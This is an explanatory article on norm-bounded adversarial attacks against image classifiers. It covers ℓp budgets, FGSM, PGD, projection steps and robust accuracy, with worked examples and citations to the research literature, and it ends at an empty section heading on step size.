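# Norm-bounded adversarial attacks: single-step and iterative methods, and accuracy as a function of the perturbation budget

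## What does a norm-bounded attack try to do?

A norm-bounded adversarial attack tries to make a machine-learning classifier mislabel an input by changing the input slightly. The attacker starts with an input that the classifier labels correctly, such as a photograph, and adds a change so small that a person still sees the same picture. "Norm-bounded" means that the size of this change, measured by a norm (a rule for the length of a list of numbers), may not exceed a fixed limit. Single-step attacks compute the change in one step, while iterative attacks build it up over many smaller steps. Accuracy under attack falls as the limit increases, so researchers also plot accuracy against the limit.

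Random noise is much less effective at fooling a model than a computed change. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, yet neural networks still classified about half correctly. Computed changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Random testing is also unlikely to find rare failures. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. This is why people who expect no real attacker still run attacks to test a model's worst case.

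### From pixels to a loss

An image classifier takes a list of numbers x, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. Image files usually store these numbers as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and most papers rescale them to run from 0 to 1. The classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each possible class and predicts the class with the highest score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

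For example, a three-class classifier might give scores of (2, 1, 0) to an image x whose correct class y is the first. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the prediction is correct. The cross-entropy loss L(x, y) is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability. The loss here is about 0.41. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. If a small change to the image moves the scores to (1.2, 1.4, 0.1), the correct class's probability falls to 0.39, the loss rises to 0.94, and the classifier predicts the second class.

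To find such a change, the attacker needs to know how the loss responds to each pixel. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives this as a list of slopes, one for each pixel value. If a pixel's slope is −3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.03, and darkening it by 0.01 raises the loss by about the same amount. These estimates hold only for small changes, because the slopes change as the image changes.

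Training adjusts the model's parameters θ (its weights) to lower the loss on fixed images, whereas an attack keeps the parameters fixed and optimises over the input, as the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) explain. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a network, works for both, so an attacker who has the model needs one forward and one backward pass for each input gradient.

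### The maximisation problem

Call the change δ, the perturbation, so that the attacked input is x + δ. Call the largest size it may have ε, the budget. The attacker then wants to solve:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

The double bars denote a norm, and p specifies which one. The first constraint confines x + δ to the norm ball, the set of all inputs within distance ε of the original. The second keeps the result a valid image. For example, a pixel at 0.02 with a permitted change of 0.04 can rise to 0.06 but can fall only to 0 (black), the lowest valid value.

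For a deep network, there is no known formula for the solution. The loss has many local maxima within the ball, and every practical attack searches for a high one.

### Four ways to measure a perturbation

The choice of norm determines which perturbations count as small. For p ≥ 1, the ℓₚ norm is computed by raising the absolute value of each entry to the power p, adding up the results and taking the p-th root. The ℓ∞ norm is the limit as p grows, and the ℓ₀ "norm" counts the nonzero entries. The table applies all four to one perturbation of a four-pixel grey image, δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0).

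| Norm | What it measures | Value for δ | Ball for an image of two pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₀ | number of entries that differ from zero | 2 | with a budget of 1, two crossing lines parallel to the axes |
| ℓ₁ | sum of the absolute values | 0.07 | a square standing on one corner |
| ℓ₂ | ordinary straight-line length | 0.05 | a disc |
| ℓ∞ | largest absolute value | 0.04 | a square with sides parallel to the axes |

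With three pixels, the ℓ₁ ball is an octahedron, the ℓ₂ ball a solid sphere and the ℓ∞ ball a cube. The ℓ₀ set with budget k contains every image that differs from the original in at most k entries, by any amount the pixel range permits. ℓ₀ is not strictly a norm, since doubling a perturbation leaves the number of changed entries the same, but researchers treat it as one. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel once if any of its three colour values differs.

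These shapes determine what an attacker can do with the whole budget. At a corner of the ℓ∞ cube, every pixel has moved by the full ε. The corners of the ℓ₁ ball lie on the axes, so a single pixel moves by ε and the rest stay unchanged. According to *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015), ℓ₀ encourages a few edits of any strength, ℓ₁ encourages localised edits while also limiting their strength, ℓ₂ favours small, less localised edits, and ℓ∞ favours a faint change spread evenly.

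A budget can be interpreted only if its norm is known. If every pixel of a 28 by 28 digit image shifts by 0.1, the perturbation has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1, an ℓ₂ norm of 2.8, an ℓ₁ norm of 78.4 and an ℓ₀ norm of 784. The pixel scale must also be known, since an ℓ∞ change of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 is 25.5 on a scale from 0 to 255.

None of the four matches human eyesight, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which comes closest. Norm-bounded attacks are also a simplification because real attackers have no reason to stay within a norm bound. Carlini and colleagues call the setting "highly limited" but defend it. They argue that a model that withstands small ℓₚ perturbations may still fail against a more realistic attack, but a model that can't withstand them will almost certainly fail against the realistic attack too. By that argument, failing under a norm-bounded attack is a more informative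 result than withstanding one.

### A high loss is not yet an error

The attacker wants a wrong label, and maximising the loss usually produces one, but a high loss does not guarantee it. In the three-class example, the attacked image had a loss of 0.94 and a wrong label. The correct class had a probability of 0.39, which left 0.61 for the other two classes. If that 0.61 had been split evenly between them, about 0.30 each, the loss would still have been 0.94 but the label would have been correct.

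A class with more than half the probability is always the predicted class, so a wrong label requires a loss of at least ln 2, about 0.69. With K classes, any loss above ln K guarantees an error, because the correct class then has probability below 1/K and some other class must have more. Between ln 2 and ln K, the loss does not determine whether the prediction is correct. The two bounds are equal when there are two classes, but with a thousand classes the range between them runs from 0.69 to 6.91.

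Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, construct a case that covers nearly the whole gap. In a version with a thousand classes, one output gives the correct class a probability of 0.0011, one wrong class 0.0009 and every other class 0.001, so the label is right but the loss is 6.8. Another output gives the correct class 0.4999 and a wrong class 0.5001, so the label is wrong but the loss is only 0.69. An attacker who ranks candidates by loss picks the first output and misses the error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) works through a similar failure inside an actual ball, using a linear classifier with two inputs and three classes, and a budget of 0.8. The perturbation with the highest cross-entropy in the ball, (0, 0.8), leaves the label correct, while another of the same length makes it wrong. Searching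 longer for the highest cross-entropy would therefore not find the error.

To address this, Robey and colleagues propose maximising the margin, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. A positive margin means the input is misclassified. If the highest margin over all wrong classes and all permitted perturbations is zero or below, no adversarial input exists in the ball. The margin therefore reflects the attack's goal more faithfully than cross-entropy does, but finding its true maximum in a deep network is just as hard. Cross-entropy remains common in practice.

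### What the attacker wants and knows

A norm and a budget describe what the attacker may change. Together with the attacker's goal and knowledge, they make up a threat model.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce a particular class t, so the attacker lowers L(x + δ, t) instead of raising L(x + δ, y). An attacker who only needs some wrong label can also run a targeted attack on each wrong class in turn and accept any misclassification that results. Carlini and Wagner regard an ordinary untargeted attack as a faster and often less accurate substitute for this procedure. In some fields, only one kind of error is useful to the attacker. For example, a malware writer wants the detector to classify malware as harmless, not to flag harmless programs as malware.

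The main division by attacker knowledge is between white-box and black-box attacks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, and justifies this strong assumption as a way to test against the worst case. Here, that knowledge includes the model's parameters, which let the attacker compute the input gradient. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system, but can use a transfer attack, which involves training or borrowing a substitute model, computing the perturbation on it, and using that perturbation against the real target.

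How well perturbations transfer between models varies a great deal. Szegedy and colleagues computed perturbations that made one small digit network misclassify every image, but a slightly larger network of the same type misclassified only 6.6% of the same altered images. Perturbations computed for a heavily regularised linear model gave the first network an error rate of 48.1%, though they were more than twice as large. In both cases, the perturbations were the smallest that would fool the source model, which is not the best choice for transfer because an input that barely crosses one model's decision boundary may not cross another's. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) finds that attacks tend to transfer better when they use the whole budget to make the source model confidently wrong.

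### Robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. An input that the model mislabels without any perturbation also counts as a failure in robust accuracy, because a perturbation of zero is within any budget.

Robust accuracy is hard to compute exactly because it depends on every perturbation within the budget. In *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note that the exact computation for ℓₚ balls is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images the model still labels correctly. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack flips 400 of those. The reported robust accuracy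 is 50%. If a second attack flips 60 of the remaining 500, the figure drops to 44%. The true value is at most 44%, and a third attack can lower the estimate but never raise it.

One successful perturbation proves that the ball contains an adversarial input, and anybody can check it by running the model on the altered image. If an attack fails, the ball may contain no adversarial input, the search may have got stuck at a low local maximum, or the attacker may have maximised the wrong quantity, as in the linear example above. The failure alone isn't enough to tell which. Methods that certify robustness by proof give a lower bound on robust accuracy, but Croce and colleagues report that the certified values are often far below the real ones.

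Defensive distillation is the standard example of how adversarial inputs can exist even when attacks fail to find them. This defence trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, and it had cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner built stronger attacks that succeeded on 100% of images.

### Where the fixed budget came from

Researchers had fooled linear spam filters with altered messages by 2004. The gradient-based work on neural networks dates from 2013, when two groups independently posed the attack as constrained optimisation. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, worked on malicious PDF files and handwritten digits. They used gradient descent to lower the classifier's "malicious" score while keeping the sample within a fixed budget, a maximum distance from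 the original. Whenever a step overshot, they moved the sample back to the edge of the permitted region. They kept lowering the score after the first misclassification because a defender can stop an attack that only just crosses the boundary by shifting the detection threshold a little.

Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial examples", chose a wrong label and looked for the smallest ℓ₂ perturbation that produced it while keeping all pixels valid. They could not solve this problem exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of perturbation size and loss, and searched for a weight that gave a small perturbation with the chosen label. This method was slow. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) instead fixed a limit on the largest change to any pixel and found a perturbation with a single gradient computation, a method they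 called the fast gradient sign method.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the fixed-budget problem inside the training objective:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over permitted δ ].

Adversarial training optimizes this objective by attacking the current model at each step and then adjusting θ to lower the loss on the attacked inputs. The inner maximum can't be computed exactly, so the attack used to approximate it determines which perturbations the model learns to resist.

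## How does a single gradient step produce an attack?

A deep network's loss is a complicated nonlinear function of its input, which makes the maximum inside the norm ball hard to find. A single-step attack maximizes a linear approximation of the loss instead. The attacker computes one gradient at the original input, assumes that it stays the same throughout the ball, and moves to the point where the approximate loss is highest.

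### From slopes to a step

Let g be the gradient of the loss at x, with one slope gᵢ for each of the n input values. For a small perturbation δ, the first-order approximation of the loss is:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The attacker cannot change L(x, y), so the task is to make the sum g·δ as large as the budget allows. This simplified problem has an exact solution for each of the usual norms.

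Under ℓ∞, each entry of δ can take any value from −ε to ε, independently of the others. The best choice is to move each entry by the full ε in the direction of its slope, so δ = ε·sign(g), where sign(g) replaces each slope with +1, −1 or 0. A pixel with a slope of 0.001 therefore moves as far as one with a slope of 5. This attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues.

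Under ℓ2, the entries of δ share one budget. The sum g·δ equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when δ points along g and has the maximum length ε. This gives δ = ε·g/‖g‖₂.

Under ℓ1, each unit of budget raises the loss by the slope of the pixel that receives it. The attacker therefore puts the whole budget on the pixel with the steepest slope.

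The altered image must stay within the valid pixel range. Under ℓ∞, the attacker can clip any value that leaves the range, and the result still solves the simplified problem. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 10 must change several pixels to use the full budget, because no pixel can move by more than 1. The best plan is to move the pixel with the largest gradient magnitude to its limit, then the pixel with the next largest, until the budget runs out.

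### The dual norm

Substituting each step into g·δ gives a predicted rise in loss of ε‖g‖₁ for the ℓ∞ attack, ε‖g‖₂ for the ℓ2 attack and ε‖g‖∞ for the ℓ1 attack. Each prediction uses the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. The dual norm of g is the largest value of g·δ over all δ of length at most 1, and the dual of ℓₚ is ℓ_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) states the general rule that, to first order, an attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the gradient.

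The quality of the prediction depends on the budget. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the signed step and the normalised step each bring the loss to within order ε² of its true maximum in their norm balls. Halving a small budget therefore halves the predicted rise but cuts the error bound to about a quarter. With a large budget or a sharply curved loss, the bound guarantees very little.

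Suppose a linear classifier computes the score s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ and predicts class A when s is positive. The input (0.3, 0.5, 0.4) has a score of 0.3, and the attacker wants to lower it with a perturbation budget of 0.1. The gradient of the score is the weight vector (2, −1, 0.5), so the attacker steps against it.

| Norm | Perturbation | Dual norm of the weights | Fall in score | New score |
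|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.087, 0.044, −0.022) | √(4 + 1 + 0.25) ≈ 2.29 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| ℓ1 | (−0.1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Only the ℓ∞ attack changes the label, but the comparison favors it because an ℓ∞ ball contains the ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls with the same budget. To keep the typical change per pixel the same across norms, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues multiply the ℓ∞ budget by n^(1/p). With three inputs, this gives an ℓ2 budget of 0.17 and an ℓ1 budget of 0.3. The ℓ2 attack then lowers the score by 0.40 and the ℓ1 attack lowers it by 0.60, and both change the label.

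### When one step is enough

The decreases in score in the table are exact because a linear score has the same gradient everywhere. The loss-maximising attack is also exact for logistic regression, which turns a linear score s into a probability for one of two classes. When class A is correct, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−s)), which depends on the input only through s and rises whenever s falls. The perturbation that lowers s the most therefore raises the loss the most, so FGSM finds the worst case in the ball.

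For such a model, we can compute robust accuracy without searching for attacks. A correctly classified input withstands every ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε if the absolute value of its score exceeds ε‖w‖₁, where w is the weight vector. In the example, an attack can change the predicted label once ε exceeds 0.3/3.5, or about 0.086.

With three or more classes, the guarantee no longer holds, even if every score is linear. The gradient of the cross-entropy then mixes the weight vectors of all the classes in proportion to their current probabilities, and this mixture changes as the input moves. Robey and colleagues also showed, in their work on the margin, that maximizing the cross-entropy does not always produce a wrong label.

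### Why small changes add up

In the three-input example, an ℓ∞ step of 0.1 moved the score by 0.35. An image can have thousands of inputs, and FGSM changes each one so that it moves the score in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues calculate the total shift as εmn for n weights of average magnitude m. With 784 pixels, weights of magnitude 0.05 and a budget of 0.1, the shift is 3.92. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is only 0.14. The FGSM shift is √784, or 28, times larger, and this ratio grows as the square root of the number of pixels. This accounts for much of the difference in effect between random noise and computed perturbations.

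The total shift grows roughly as √n, where n is the number of inputs, rather than in proportion to n as the formula suggests. This is because the standard way of initialising a network makes individual weights smaller as n rises, roughly as 1/√n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this growth for a broad class of untrained networks and test it on trained ones, using CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. They enlarged the images to as much as 256 by 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, which added no information. Clean accuracy stayed the same, but the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grew with √n and the networks became easier to attack.

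Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that a larger shift in the score matters only if the score has not grown as much. They trained one linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, the standard collection of 28 by 28 handwritten digits, and another on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the test digits took an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra pixels did not make the classifier more fragile.

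Regularisation, which pushes training towards simpler solutions, probably explains the disagreement. Tanay and Griffin report that it controls how vulnerable their linear classifiers are. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, stronger regularisation reduced the growth with image size until there was none. Extra inputs make a large gradient possible, but whether a model has one depends on its training.

### What FGSM achieved in 2014

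Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on models of the time. On MNIST with a budget of 0.25, a softmax classifier with no hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the attacked digits. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% and assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. The attack raised the error rate of a logistic regression model trained only on 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. On a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% with a budget of 0.1, measured on the pixel scale after preprocessing.

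A budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the full range from black to white, and the changes are easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this budget by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all either black or white, so people can still read the digits. These results showed that one gradient was enough to break undefended models, but they provide little evidence about how a modern robust model would fare.

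### Variants of the single step

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, compare several attacks that also compute only one gradient. One of them is a targeted version of FGSM, in which the attacker steps against the gradient of the loss for the target class t:

δ = −ε·sign(gradient of L(x, t)).

The target may be a random class or the class with the lowest predicted probability. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, an undefended Inception v3 network had an error rate of 69% to 73% after one step towards the least likely class, for budgets from 2 to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. With FGSM, the error rate was 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32.

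Another variant of FGSM replaces the true label with the model's predicted label. The perturbation stays the same for correctly classified images, but the attacker no longer needs to know the true label, and the perturbation cannot leak that label to a model trained on FGSM images. Kurakin and colleagues also tried a step that makes the predicted probabilities as even as possible, and steps that rescale the gradient instead of taking its sign.

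The attacker can also start from a random point in the ball. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) uses this method to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training, and it gives the ℓ2 version. The attacker draws a random perturbation δ⁰ from the ball, computes the gradient at x + δ⁰, and adds a normalised step of length α to δ⁰. If the resulting perturbation is longer than ε, the attacker shrinks it to length ε. The ℓ∞ version uses the sign of the gradient and clips each entry of the perturbation to [−ε, ε]. The attack still needs only one gradient, but its result varies from run to run.

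### Are networks vulnerable because they are linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial inputs exist because deep networks are too linear, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had suspected extreme nonlinearity. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because they are easy to train, and small coordinated changes to the input then add up as they do in a linear classifier. The success of FGSM was part of their evidence. They also moved a digit along the FGSM direction and found that the class scores changed almost linearly, with wrong labels over wide stretches of the path. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier idea that adversarial inputs lie in tiny scattered pockets.

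Tanay and Griffin reply that linearity alone is not enough to produce adversarial examples. They built two classes of 100 by 100 images whose left halves were random noise and whose right halves were all black or all white. A linear classifier separated the classes perfectly by giving weight only to the right half. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person would then be unsure of the class too. They also point out a difference that the linear account does not predict. The perturbations that fool linear models on MNIST are plainly visible and look like an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas those that fool deep networks on photographs look like faint noise.

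A more direct test measures how linear a network is along the path of the attack. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass positive values through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network is exactly linear, and *Mathematical Analysis of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses this fact to guarantee that a targeted FGSM step works if ε is small enough. At realistic budgets, units switch. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) computed every linear piece on the line from an image to its misclassified FGSM version and found many. For normally trained networks, the median FGSM direction crossed 1.36 times as many pieces as a random direction. The gradient at the original image also differed from the gradients further along the line by more than 250% on average. Sotoudeh and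 Thakur conclude that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption.

The number of pieces is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring pieces can have almost the same slope. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that this happens in wide two-layer networks with random weights. For example, such a network might have 10,000 inputs and 10,000 hidden ReLU units. By a rough calculation, moving an input of length 100 a distance of 1 in a random direction switches about 30 units, and so crosses about 30 boundaries between pieces, but changes the gradient by less than a tenth. The function is nearly linear over distances that are short compared with the input's length, and a single gradient step changes the sign of the output with high probability. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer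 Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to deeper random networks of fixed depth.

The theory is much narrower for trained networks. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) proves near-linearity for trained two-layer networks, but only when the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and only in directions perpendicular to it. *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves a similar result for trained networks under different assumptions about the data.

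The 250% figure measures change in the whole gradient, but the rise in loss from an FGSM step depends only on the slope in the direction of the step. Suppose the gradient is (1, 1) at the start and (3.5, −1.5) further on. The change is 250% of the original gradient's length, but the slope along the FGSM direction (1, 1) is 2 in both places. The attack would raise the loss by exactly as much as the linear approximation predicted. It would also miss a better route, which the attacker could find by recomputing the gradient and reversing the second coordinate. A single step can therefore succeed on a network that is far from linear, so its success is only weak evidence for linearity. Melamed and colleagues report that a linear approximation predicts a model's output well along both random and adversarial steps, which is compatible with large changes in the full gradient.

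The size of the budget also matters. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 0.005, less than a sixth of the usual 8/255, and found that the average size of the gradient almost determined how vulnerable a network was, even to iterative attacks. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found that the FGSM error rate stayed between 63% and 69% while the budget grew sixteenfold. If the network had been close to linear over that range, the larger steps should have caused far more errors.

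Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation instead. They estimate that the images a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class vary in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with roughly 20 for natural images of that class. They argue that a region spanning so many dimensions is likely to pass close to any given image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy. This explanation need not conflict with the linear account, since a linear classifier also assigns each class a region of full dimension. But the same is true for Tanay and Griffin's half-black and half-white images, and those two kinds of image are far apart, so dimension alone does not determine how close the nearest error is.

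The claim that networks are *too* linear has the least support. If it were right, robust networks should be less linear than ordinary ones, but measurements suggest they are more linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear pieces around images in networks trained for robustness. On 10,000 ImageNet images, *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) found that under random perturbations, robust models deviated from linearity by about two orders of magnitude less than a normally trained one. A model can be both linear and robust because the predicted rise in loss is ε times the dual norm of the gradient, so a nearly linear model is safe if its slopes are small compared with the margin by which it gets the label right.

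## How do iterative attacks search the same ball?

An iterative attack uses the same norm and budget as FGSM, but it takes many small steps and computes a new gradient before each one. The linear approximation then has to hold only over one step, instead of across the whole ball.

### A loss that peaks inside the ball

Suppose an image has a single pixel, moving that pixel by δ raises the loss by δ − 5δ², and the budget is 0.2. The slope of the loss is 1 − 10δ, which equals 1 at the original image. A single-step attack treats this slope as constant throughout the ball, so it moves the pixel all the way to δ = 0.2, for a predicted gain of 0.2. But the slope reaches zero at δ = 0.1 and is negative beyond that, so the second half of the move cancels the gain from the first. The actual gain is 0.2 − 5 × 0.2² = 0.

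With steps of 0.05, an iterative attack first reaches δ = 0.05, for a gain of 0.0375. The slope there is 0.5, so it takes another step in the same direction and reaches δ = 0.1, for a gain of 0.05. The slope is now zero, so the attack stops there, at the highest loss in the ball. FGSM could not have produced this perturbation, because its only step has size ε and the perturbation is half that size.

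The step size of 0.05 happens to reach the peak exactly in two steps. Fixed steps that are too large make the attack oscillate around a peak without settling on it. With steps of 0.08, the pixel goes to 0.08 and then alternates between 0.16 and 0.08, with gains of 0.032 and 0.048 respectively. With steps of 0.15, it alternates between 0.15 and 0, so after an even number of steps the attack is back at the original image.

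### The loop, line by line

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced the basic iterative method as a simple extension of FGSM. Mądry and colleagues later made a close relative of it, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack. Under ℓ∞, both use the update

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(gᵗ)),

where xᵗ is the attacked image after t steps, gᵗ is the gradient of the loss at xᵗ, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which replaces a point outside the permitted set with the nearest point inside it. A full run goes as follows:

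1. Choose a starting point x⁰. The basic iterative method starts at the original image x, and PGD usually starts at a random point in the ball around x.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass at xᵗ to get the gradient there.
3. Add α to every pixel value with a positive slope and subtract α from every one with a negative slope.
4. Return any value that is now more than ε from its *original* value to the edge of the ball.
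5. Clip any value that has left the valid pixel range.
6. Compare the new point with the best one so far, keep the better of the two, and either stop or go back to the gradient computation.

If a pixel starts at 250 on the 0 to 255 scale and ε = 8, the ball allows values from 242 to 258, which the pixel range cuts to 242 to 255. With α = 2 and a slope that stays positive, the pixel moves to 252, 254 and then 255, where it stays. If the slope later changes sign, the pixel can move back down. The projection always measures distance from the original image. If it measured from the previous step instead, the total perturbation could grow beyond ε.

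PGD is called "descent" because it descends the negative of the loss, which is the same as climbing the loss. The targeted version changes the step in the same way as targeted FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues aimed it at the least likely class, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another.

Mądry and colleagues say they use the sign of the gradient because it makes the step size easy to choose. Each step moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient by exactly α, however small the gradient is, so an attack that starts at the original image can reach the edge of the ball in ε/α steps. A step proportional to the raw gradient would be far too short or far too long, depending on the model. The normalised step of the ℓ2 version has the same advantage.

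Papers use the two names inconsistently. In the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), PGD has the parameters of the basic iterative method plus a switch for a random initial perturbation. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that starts at the original image as the simplest form of PGD. Reports of "PGD" results therefore need to include the attack's starting point.

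### Getting back into the ball

Under ℓ∞, the limits on one pixel do not depend on any other pixel, so the attacker can find the nearest permitted point by clipping each value separately. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) proves that clipping to the ball and to the pixel range, in either order, gives the exact projection. Together, the two limits require the change to pixel i to lie between max(−ε, −xᵢ) and min(ε, 1 − xᵢ).

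Under ℓ2, the attacker shrinks a perturbation δ longer than ε by multiplying it by ε/‖δ‖₂. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo derive this formula by splitting a vector into its length and direction. The attacker must also clip the image to the valid pixel range, and the order of rescaling and clipping affects the result. Liang and colleagues show that both orders produce a permitted image, but neither is guaranteed to give the nearest one.

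For example, suppose ε = 0.1, a step has produced δ = (0.2, 0.1), and the first pixel can rise by only 0.05 before it is fully white. The nearest permitted perturbation is (0.05, 0.087). Clipping first gives (0.05, 0.1), and rescaling then gives (0.045, 0.089), which is very close to the nearest one. Rescaling first gives (0.089, 0.045), and clipping then gives (0.05, 0.045), which has a length of 0.067 and so leaves a third of the budget unused. Liang and colleagues likewise found that clipping first was a much better approximation in practice.

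Both the projection and the step are more complicated for the ℓ1 norm. To project onto an ℓ1 ball, the attacker shrinks every change by the same amount and sets any change smaller than that amount to zero. With a budget of 0.6, the perturbation (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.4, 0.2, 0). Finding this amount takes about as much computation as sorting the pixel values.

Suppose the first pixel can rise by only 0.2. Clipping the projected perturbation gives (0.2, 0.2, 0), which uses 0.4 of the budget, but the nearest permitted perturbation is (0.2, 0.3, 0.1), which uses all of it. Croce and Hein (2021) report in *Mind the Box* that two earlier ℓ1 versions of PGD had this flaw and so could not reach part of the permitted set. The flaw matters most under ℓ1 because the budgets are large. Croce and Hein use 12 for CIFAR-10 images, compared with a standard 0.5 under ℓ2, and a single pixel value can't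 change by more than 1. They show how to compute the exact projection in about the same time as the flawed one. In tests on two CIFAR-10 models, the exact projection gave higher losses and lower robust accuracy in almost every case.

The steepest ℓ1 step changes only the pixel value with the largest slope, so 100 such steps could change at most 100 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The earlier attacks avoided this by spreading each step over many of the values with the largest slopes. Croce and Hein partly justify this approach by showing that, when pixel values must also stay within their valid range, the steepest step that uses the whole budget ε changes more than 2ε values on average for random images, or more than 24 at a budget of 12. Their own attack starts by changing a fifth of all values at once and changes fewer per step as the run goes on.

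### Starting at the image or at random

An attack that starts at the original image takes its first step in the FGSM direction. It is also deterministic, so rerunning it gives the same result. If the loss has a low peak on one side of the image and a higher one on the other, and the slope at the image leads towards the low peak, the attack climbs that peak every time.

A random start breaks this dependence. The attacker draws each pixel's initial change uniformly between −ε and ε, and different draws can lead to different peaks. With random restarts, the attacker runs the attack several times, each from a new draw, and keeps the best result for each image. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), most attacks benefit from restarts, especially against models trained for robustness.

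The disadvantage of a random start is that it can be further from the peak than the original image is. In the one-pixel example, a start at δ = −0.13 has a loss 0.21 below that of the original image. With steps of 0.05, the attack takes five steps to pass the peak from there, compared with two to reach it from the original image. In the worst case, a pixel has to cross the whole ball, a distance of 2ε. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L₁-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) therefore uses 40 steps, each of size ε/40 when the run starts at the image and 2ε/40 when it starts at random, so that every pixel can reach every permitted value.

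### Step size, step count and restarts

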